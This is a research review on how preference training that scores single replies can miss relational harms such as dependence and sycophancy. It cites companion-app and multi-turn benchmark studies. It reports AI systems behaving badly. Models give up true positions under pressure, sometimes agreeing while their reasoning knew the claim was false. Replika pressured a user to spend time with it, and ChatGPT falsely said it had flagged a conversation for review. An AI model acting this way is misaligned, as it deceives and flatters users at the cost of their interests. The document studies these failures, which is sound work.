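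A judge who sees many turns can still respond to a pattern. If a user asks for the same reassurance every night, forty times in one conversation, raters may mark down another reassuring reply, and the reward model can learn from their choices. But if the user opens a new chat each night, the judge sees only one request, unless the software carries something over from earlier chats.

Judges can also guess at later effects, as in the constitutional AI example of the parent whose daughter got into a fight. The premise is therefore too strong if it means that later effects have no influence. It holds in a narrower sense, because training can reward a judge's forecast but never checks whether it came true.

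### How the original method looked further ahead

Learning from preferences does not have to work this way. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games five years before InstructGPT. Raters watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A clip contains many steps, so the researchers trained a reward model to score every step and applied the Bradley–Terry model to the totals:

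P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(sum of step scores in clip 1 − sum of step scores in clip 2)

These raters saw much less context than Anthropic's workers. Their instructions read "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and Atari raters were also told to disregard how the player had got into its situation. Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length partly to limit the raters' work. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required far more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and they took longer to judge.

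The policy, however, was trained over a longer horizon than one clip. It maximised the sum of the predicted step scores, with each step counting slightly less than the one before. For the Atari games the discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away still counted for 37 per cent of its full value. A hundred steps took only about seven seconds, or four clips, but that was enough for the policy to accept a low score in return for higher ones later. One simulated robot learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips in a row, landing each one in a position from which it could start the next.

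| | What the judge sees | What receives the score | How far ahead the objective looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots and games | A clip of 1–2 seconds | The clip, as a sum of steps | Beyond the clip, with a discount |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | A prompt, seldom a chat | One reply | To the end of the reply |
| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic's RLHF | The conversation so far | One reply | To the end of the reply |
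| Constitutional AI | The conversation so far and a principle | One reply | To the end of the reply |
| DPO | Whatever context the data set includes | One reply | To the end of the reply |

The short horizon thus came with the application to language models, probably because it is harder to find out what happens after each action. A simulator can work out the result of a robot's step at almost no cost, so the policy can practise for thousands of hours. What follows an assistant's reply depends on a person, so a developer has to pay people to continue the conversation, wait for real users or build a model that imitates them.

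### Twenty nights

Suppose the user comes back on 20 nights and the assistant always gives the same kind of reply. The raters' votes depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding 1 to both changes nothing for a single-turn objective. With 1 added, reply A (comfort alone) scores 1.85 per visit and reply B (comfort and a question back) scores 1.0, so a single-turn objective favors A.

Now suppose that each A also makes the user slightly worse at settling down without help, at a cost of 0.1 on every later night. The first A incurs this cost 19 times, the second 18 times, and so on:

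A every night: 20 × 1.85 − 0.1 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 37 − 19 = 18

B every night: 20 × 1.0 = 20

B scores higher on an objective that counts all 20 nights, but the downside of A builds up slowly. A leads by 10.85 to 7 after one week and by 16.8 to 14 after two, and B moves ahead only on the nineteenth night. A developer who followed users for two weeks would conclude that A was better for them.

A fixed end date causes another problem, because losses after it don't count. The best plan for these 20 nights is to give B on the first 11 and A on the last nine, for a total of 24.05. Discounting later nights avoids this cut-off. If each night counts γ times as much as the one before, giving A gains 0.85 tonight and loses 0.1 × γ / (1 − γ) later, so B is the better reply when γ is above about 0.895.

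This assumes that somebody measures the cost. If the developer adds up only the ratings, A now wins by 37 to 5, because users who get A return on all 20 nights, while users who get B come five times and then no longer need to ask. The longer horizon is then worse than a single-turn objective, because it rewards the assistant for every night the user still needs it.

Even with the penalty of 0.1 restored, B still loses by 18 to 5. The 15 nights when the user stays away score zero because raters only score conversations, and B overtakes A only if each of those nights is worth more than about 0.87. Christiano and colleagues did not face this problem because they had removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, so that an episode's ending would not give the policy clues about its goal. When every run has the same length, adding a constant to each step's score changes all the totals equally,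 but a developer can't hold constant how often people come back.

Recommender systems have a similar history. Denton and colleagues recount that early systems optimised for clicks and likes. Researchers and platforms later saw that these often diverge from users' longer-term interests and turned to "long-term value", but they mostly measured it as retention or continued engagement, which can miss or even worsen problems like addiction. A small 2017 experiment also shows that optimising an incomplete measure over a long horizon can produce unintended behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model for Pong captured only part of the goal. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

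Denton and colleagues therefore ask when immediate preferences conflict with a long-term target, rather than asking developers simply to replace one with the other. They see a danger of paternalism in deciding for people what is good for them. A developer who sets the cost of an A at 0.1 has made such a decision for the user, who may think a good night's sleep is well worth that cost.

### Do good habits carry over?

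The short horizon might not matter much. A model that has learned to be honest and considerate in single replies may stay so throughout a long conversation, which would make training on whole conversations unnecessary. Preference training does generalise in other ways. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages, although more than 96 per cent of its data was in English. Anthropic's preference model was also almost as accurate late in a conversation as near the start.

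But when crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's finished policies, the improvement was much smaller than the preference model had predicted. Bai and colleagues traced a significant part of the shortfall to a difference between training and real conversations. During training, the policy only ever added the last reply to a conversation that other models had produced. In a real chat, a model has to continue from its own earlier replies, which it never did in this training.

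Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that models usually receive in one message and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. In one, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. Across six kinds of task, the average performance of 15 models fell from 90 to 65 per cent, and a drop appeared even in two-turn conversations. The models' best attempts got only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

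Preference training may not be the main reason models do worse in multi-turn conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to a failure to understand what the user wants rather than a lack of ability, and reports a method that recovers a significant part of the loss. *MARS-Bench* (2025) found that most models did worse when the same content was spread over 10 or 20 turns, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It attributes part of this decline to the special markers between messages, which take up some of the model's attention. If so, that part is a formatting problem that better ratings wouldn't solve.

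Tests of sycophancy are closer to the nightly question, since the user asking it also hopes for a particular answer. For *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), Hong, Byun and colleagues built 500 five-turn dialogues and recorded when a model first abandoned its position and how often it changed sides. *FIGS* (2026), a later test, argues that this method misses a model that gives way gradually without changing sides, because it labels each reply separately. The 2025 method also counts every change of mind as a failure, since its simulated user never offers a good reason for one.

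*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversations to 25 turns. It used 100 factual errors and 100 requests for advice that rested on a stereotype. A language model plays a user who is sure of something false, for example that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. The simulated user never gives in and bases each new argument on the tested model's last reply. The conversation ends in a "collapse" if the tested model states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

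| Model | Factual errors: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For the factual errors, these rates include the 2 to 8 per cent of cases in which a model failed to give the correct position in its first reply. The rates can only rise as conversations get longer, because a collapsed conversation stays in the count, so a rise doesn't show that models grow steadily weaker. Claude Sonnet 5 still held its position after five turns in 58 factual conversations, 20 of which collapsed in the next five turns. Only two of the 30 that lasted 15 turns collapsed in the five after that.

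A small risk in each reply adds up over a long conversation. If a model holds firm in 97 per cent of its replies, and the replies are independent, it will give way at least once in 53 per cent of 25-turn conversations. A rater who sees one reply at a time would consider such a model very reliable.

Ignorance doesn't explain most of the collapses. Where a model's written reasoning was available, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of collapses, depending on the model and the task. In the traffic-light example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning identified the agreement as a lie, but the model agreed anyway. Models weakened their position after 44 per cent of emotional appeals, compared with 26 per cent for all tactics together. This is concerning for assistants that talk to worried people, though the comparison wasn't controlled because the simulated user chose its own tactics.

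The models resisted stereotypes better than factual errors. Tang and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches them to defend a fact against someone who keeps arguing. If so, habits learned from single replies carry over at least partly to long conversations on subjects the training covered, but the harmlessness data of 2022 did not cover dependence on reassurance.

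Few real users would argue for 25 turns without giving way, so the rates measure resistance to unusual pressure. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 20 per cent of factual conversations when the user followed a fixed script, compared with 50 per cent when the user adapted to its replies. Claude Sonnet 5 both played the user and judged the replies, though a human annotator agreed with 88 per cent of its verdicts in a sample of 100. Like Laban's group, Tang and colleagues tested finished models that developers had trained in several ways. Neither study compared training on single replies with training on whole conversations, so neither can show that the short horizon caused the failures.

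OpenAI described a failure of this kind in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025 at the time of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI didn't say how often this happens, but its statement concerns real conversations and serious harm, so it is stronger evidence than any of the simulated tests that safety training doesn't automatically carry over to long conversations.

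The weakness can also be reduced. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates meant to help the assistant notice risk that emerges over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 per cent in those involving suicide and self-harm.

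## What a relational harm is, and whether one reply can show it

Whether the second premise holds, that relational harms do not show in one reply, depends partly on what counts as a relational harm.

### Two accounts of relational harm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected 35,390 excerpts from conversations with the companion app Replika, which 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Most were screenshots of a few exchanges. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o coded the rest. Harmful behaviour appeared in 29.3 per cent of the excerpts. The rate in everyday use is probably different, since people choose which moments to post.

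| Harmful behaviour | Share of harmful cases |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence, including unwanted sexual advances | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Encouraging substance abuse or self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

A relational transgression breaks the spoken or unspoken rules of a relationship. Half of these cases involved disregard. In one, a user wrote that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika changed the subject to Monday and work. The others involved control, manipulation or infidelity.

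These are all things the app did. Zhang and colleagues use "relational harm" for two kinds of damage that may result: damage to the user's relationships with other people and damage to the user's ability to form and keep them. For example, someone who spends every evening with a companion app may lose touch with friends, and someone whom the app always affirms may get worse at listening or settling a quarrel. The study did not measure these consequences.

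Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, define relational harm more theoretically, as a change in people's attachments that makes reciprocal human relationships harder. They include one-sided attachment to a system that has nothing at stake, the loss of human relationships and the skills they require, and harm to the user's partner and friends. They also distinguish harms caused by a single bad output from those that build up over a conversation or over months, without any one output that a reviewer could call wrong.

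The nightly question fits neither account neatly. The user may keep their partner and all their friends but lose the ability to calm down without help. A broader definition that covers this case is that a relational harm is a harm to a user that arises from a pattern of interaction with the system over time, such as dependence, isolation or coercive guidance. This definition leaves out harms to partners and friends.

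This definition could make the second premise true automatically, since no pattern fits into one reply. But one reply may still be evidence of a pattern, just as a doctor can sometimes recognise a slow disease from one symptom. For training, it matters whether a single reply gives a judge enough evidence to mark it down, even if the damage takes months.

### Content, flattery, heavy use and companionship

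Harmful content can do damage in a single message. For example, Replika once called a user a failure, which would hurt as much on the first day of use as on the hundredth.

A reply can be sycophantic, and sycophancy may cause relational harm. One flattering answer about a poem is unlikely to end a friendship, but flattery about a quarrel might. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act for the benefit of others.

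A message count alone cannot distinguish a student who uses a chatbot heavily to prepare for an exam from someone who can't get through an evening without it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised study with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages, therefore measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately, to examine how each relates to loneliness.

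Companionship can also do good. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than typical students but felt well supported by the app, and 3 per cent reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, but it is a good reason not to count an attachment as a harm in itself.

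### Five cases

| Case | What a judge would need |
|---|---|
| A companion app pressures a user to spend more time with it | The reply and the message before it |
| ChatGPT encourages a user's delusions for weeks | A few messages to see many of the faults, the history to see the spiral |
| An assistant gives the same reassurance every night | All the chats, and how the user copes without the assistant |
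| A student uses an assistant every day | How the student's work changes, ideally with a test taken alone |
| Users grieve when a company changes a companion's personality | The company's decision, which is not in any chat |

In the first case, from Zhang's data, a user asked Replika whether to leave work early, and it said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me!!" Anyone who reads the exchange can see the pressure. The whole taxonomy is based on short excerpts like this one and the users' posts about them, and the two human coders agreed acceptably well on every category. The second premise is therefore false as a claim about all relational harms.

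The case of Allan Brooks is harder. In May 2025, conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness and believed this for about three weeks, until another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes his analysis of more than a million words of the transcripts.

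Many of the faults were visible in individual messages. Adler ran the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT, and Futurism reports that they found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages and affirmations of Brooks's uniqueness in more than 90 per cent. The sample was 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review. ChatGPT has no such function, so a judge who knew the product could have caught the false claim without reading the earlier messages.

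Agreement is often right, so a judge who sees one agreeable reply can't conclude much from it. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is a delusional spiral, and that a classifier flags firm agreement in 85 per cent of replies in a spiral and 30 per cent of replies elsewhere. (Apart from the 85 per cent, these numbers are invented.) Each flagged reply multiplies the odds of a spiral by 0.85/0.30, or about 2.8. After one flagged reply, the probability is only 0.3 per cent. After ten in a row, it would be 97 per cent if the replies were independent. Replies in the same conversation aren't, so the real increase would be smaller, but the evidence still builds up over several replies, and a judge who sees only one can't use it.

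In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model checked each message for 28 features, with only the three preceding messages as context. Even with this limited context, it found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21 per cent. It matched the researchers' majority verdict in 78 per cent of a validation sample.

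Harmlessness training already targets some of these kinds of failure. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10 per cent. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

All 19 people had been harmed, however, and the study had no comparison group of unharmed users. So it shows that a close-up judge can see warning signs, but not that these signs distinguish a dangerous conversation from an enthusiastic one. Other findings came only from the longer record. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. This may be because affection keeps people talking, or because people who are settling in for a long talk become more affectionate.

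A judge may do better with the whole dialogue. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a language model given the full conversation detected signs of one-sided attachment, sometimes as early as the user's first message. The test used only 30 dialogues, all written by Claude, and real users may give subtler signs.

The nightly question is the clearest case for the second premise. If the user opens a new chat each night and asks in the same words, a reward model must give reply A (comfort alone) the same score on the first night and the fortieth, however well the developer trained it. With access to the earlier chats, it could score the two nights differently, but those chats still wouldn't show whether a user who stopped asking had recovered or switched to another chatbot.

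A student who asks for help with calculus every evening also leaves a record of daily visits. If the questions get harder and the student starts to catch their own mistakes, the assistant is probably teaching them something, and marking down frequent use alone would penalise that teaching. If they paste in the same type of exercise each time, they may be relying on the assistant instead of learning a skill they need. A judge could see some of this difference in the full history, but an exam without the assistant would be better evidence.

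In the last case, no reply is at fault. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika's maker removed the app's romantic and sexual features without warning its users. Many reported grief, and some described their companions as "lobotomized". Pasandi and Pasandi cite a Harvard Business School paper that found that posts about mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of all posts on the users' Reddit forum. Earlier replies had helped to create the attachment, but the company's decision caused the loss, and better training of the model would not have given users notice of the change.

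### What trials of repeated use have found

These cases show how harm might arise, but not how often it does or whether the model's behaviour causes it. People who are already lonely or unwell may use chatbots more, so researchers need to assign the model's behaviour at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), with 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

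The chatbot was Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that the researchers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding it made the model warmer and more relationship-seeking, for instance more likely to show emotion or talk about itself. Subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. Each participant talked to a version with one of five strengths, from −1 to +1, about either personal matters or British politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

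| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
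| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

People became more attached to the warmer models even as the appeal wore off, and their health neither improved nor declined as a result. Participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly lower emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once, while the politics group did better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit rather than direct harm, though they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

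They also looked for participants who grew sadder at parting from the model while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence forming. Of all participants, 23 per cent showed this pattern. They estimate that one more person will show it for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When they compared personal conversations with a relationship-seeking model to political ones with a relationship-avoiding model, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

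A sceptic can fairly object to calling this dependence. Sadness that something is ending is not addiction, and it rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end, 44 per cent chose to say goodbye to the model, but people are often polite to machines. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that severe dependence involves pursuing something despite harm to one's well-being or livelihood, and they did not find this. They think it more likely that heavy use crowds out healthier activities. The study also covered only a few minutes of use a day over four weeks, so it cannot establish what happens to someone who talks to a companion for hours every day for a year.

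In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to have a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem reported following the model's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Among people with the most serious problems, 62 per cent still reported following it. Well-being fell briefly among those who had discussed a problem, but in the longer term it did not differ from that of the control group.

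Reviewers judged that only 0.09 per cent of the model's messages might contain harmful advice, and the researchers had filtered these out before anyone saw them. One short conversation can therefore influence what people do without any visible fault in the replies or any measurable lasting effect on well-being. A single session can't show whether months of such advice would weaken someone's own judgement.

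Some people clearly benefit from chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved significantly compared with people on a waiting list. The chatbot's purpose probably matters, since Kirk's participants talked to a general-purpose model about their feelings and showed no measurable benefit.

Randomised trials partly solve the problem of tracing outcomes to a model's behaviour, but researchers can't ethically assign someone to a month like Allan Brooks's. Luettgau and colleagues avoided intensive and crisis use partly for this reason. The evidence is therefore stronger for small average effects on ordinary users than for severe harm to a few.

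Kirk's study also narrows the second premise. The researchers needed four weeks to measure how relationship-seeking affects people, but the behaviour is visible in a single reply. GPT-4.1 scored single responses from 100 models for it, using a written rubric, and the scores rose between 2023 and 2025. Once a trial has linked a visible trait to a later harm, a developer can tell a judge of single replies to mark that trait down. So researchers need the history to discover the link, but developers don't always need it to act on the link.

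This works only for traits that are visible in a reply. It would also need care, because attachment peaked when warmth was at a moderate strength of about 0.5 and was lower at full strength, where the model's behaviour put people off. A judge who penalised only the most effusive replies would miss the ones that people become most attached to. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a strength of 0.28.

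### Can preferences teach obligations?

In a paper mainly about the moral standing of AI systems, Pasandi and Pasandi go further and argue that training on preferences cannot represent relational ethics at all, because "relational obligations are not preferences". They take a preference to be what a user would choose if asked, whereas an obligation can arise from a system's design without anyone choosing it, as when memory and a consistent persona lead a user to form a bond. They add that no preference pair captures the attachment that builds up over weeks and months.

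Raters' votes do not determine what a company owes its users. Even if seventy raters in a hundred prefer the comforting reply, the developer may still have a duty not to make the user dependent on it. But a model can learn to act on an obligation whatever justifies it. A developer can instruct the judge to choose the reply that better respects a duty, as in constitutional AI. The 2023 principle about not building a relationship with the user was an attempt to teach something close to a relational obligation through preference pairs.

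The claim about preference pairs also depends on what raters compare. Christiano and colleagues' raters compared clips of behaviour rather than single actions, and in principle a judge could compare one month of conversations with another and choose the one that left the user better off. This would be slow and expensive and require knowledge of the user's life, but these are practical obstacles. The claim holds without qualification only for duties that no reply can fulfil, such as giving users notice before changing a companion's personality.

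Ifländer and colleagues argue instead that the difficulty is measurement. They say that reorienting training would require signals of well-being that do not yet exist, and that users' reports at the time are not enough, because people don't always recognise what is happening to them. The claim that no such signals exist is slightly too strong, since Kirk's team measured attachment every week and psychosocial health before and after the trial. But most of those measures were self-reports, so the objection to users' reports applies to them too.

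Measuring well-being would also not settle what developers should aim for. In 2025 Kirk and colleagues proposed "socioaffective alignment", which Ifländer and colleagues describe as optimising a system's behaviour for the user's well-being over time, with attention to dependence and the loss of autonomy. Ifländer and colleagues consider it the closest approach to their own, but object that it does not establish which emotional effects are impermissible. For example, an average well-being score could rise because a user sleeps better, even if the user has also become more reliant on the assistant and would never have agreed to that exchange.

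## Whether approval of a reply tracks the user's interests

The third premise is that people's approval of a reply is a poor proxy for their longer-term interests. Approval does reflect some of those interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says users' ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. People are worse at judging effects that have not appeared yet. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. A specialist who rated the tool after a good week would have had no reason to give it a low rating.

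Researchers have studied this problem most closely in sycophancy, where people like a reply partly because it agrees with them.

### How comparisons come to reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the votes themselves. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then predicted the votes with a formula much like the Bradley–Terry model:

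P(A beats B) = σ( sum over the features of weight × difference )

For each feature, the difference between replies A and B is 1 if A has more of it, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of votes it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

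No feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can turn a slight preference among voters into a strong tendency in the model. If two replies differ only in whether they agree with the user, and the one that agrees wins 56 per cent of votes, their scores differ by 0.24. If both replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, RLHF's optimal policy agrees with the user 92 per cent of the time.

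Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive, sycophantic replies that endorsed them with truthful ones. When the truthful reply corrected the user without explaining the mistake, the preference model scored the sycophantic reply higher 95 per cent of the time. When the truthful reply included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still did better in 45 per cent of cases. Crowdworkers also preferred the truthful explanations overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were judging someone else's beliefs. So raters can reward sycophancy without being flattered, because they can't tell that a persuasive reply is wrong.

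When the researchers sampled up to 32 replies and kept the one this preference model scored highest, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often than the original model's did. During reinforcement learning, however, feedback on users' arguments became more biased towards what the users wanted to hear. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

### Where in training sycophancy begins

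Many researchers have since attributed sycophancy mainly to preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies the preference data as the root cause and proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false claim. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement and a way to know which claims are false. The penalty would not obviously apply when the user asks each night whether their partner still loves them, because nobody can look up the answer.

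Other studies found sycophancy in base models, before any preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they count changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs the model's initial lead for that answer:

lead = ln P(own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

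push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

For example, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the user's suggested answer 20 per cent has a log-odds lead of 1.1, so a push of 2 from the user's claim changes its answer. A model that starts with 90 and 1 per cent has a lead of 4.5 and keeps its answer under the same push. The second model looks less sycophantic, although the user's claim influenced both equally.

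Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. They found that the habit of following a claim in the prompt and the habit of giving up an answer when the user objects have different origins. Every base model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models largely kept an answer they had already given when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. All the later versions gave up their answers more often than their base models did, and when the user named an alternative, most gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones.

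These later versions include models that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet preference training, so votes can't be the only reason models defer to users. Votes can still make the deference worse, as they did when Olmo 3 was trained with DPO. A developer who removed every vote for a flattering reply would still start with a model that defers to users, and would need to use the remaining votes to train that tendency away.

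### What agreeable advice does to people

Agreement matters for the third premise only if it harms people who like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using advice about personal conflicts. They first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave them to 11 models released in 2025 or earlier. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average.

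The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past in eight exchanges with a version of GPT-4o. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

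| | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, labelled as human or AI advice (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

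People gave higher ratings to advice that left them less willing to repair a relationship. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that the advice came from an AI changed how they judged the conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic advice.

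The comparison probably overstates the effect of sycophancy. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report instructing the other chat model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism that made people doubt themselves, and it is not surprising that they preferred the model that didn't condemn them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in the live chat, so some participants may also have been right to feel more confident.

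In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants to examine how sycophantic advice affects people's relationships with friends and family. They compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second pass removed any leftover praise from the neutral model's replies. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic model expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked enough about their situation (0.26).

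The largest of the five studies followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations of at least seven turns about personal matters, often involving a questionable decision such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants consistently rated the sycophantic model as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), and their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI was 0.37 points smaller.

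Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would report more social satisfaction than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56 per cent of the time. The sycophantic model didn't reduce the time people spent with others or how well they felt other people understood them, or affect their emotional well-being. The researchers link the drop in satisfaction to how the AI compared with the people in participants' lives. People who used the neutral model felt better understood by other humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic model.

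In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that some of the effect in the Science experiments came from the critical model, though the two groups of researchers asked different questions. The three-week trial tests the third premise more directly because it measured both approval after each conversation and social satisfaction over the trial. Approval and social satisfaction moved slightly in opposite directions.

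### What users rate highly in real conversations

Participants in an experiment talk to the model they are assigned. To find out what happens when people choose their own topics, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's true values, so they mainly measured the potential for each of these:

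| Kind of potential | A severe case |
|---|---|
| Distorting beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Distorting value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant |
| Distorting actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

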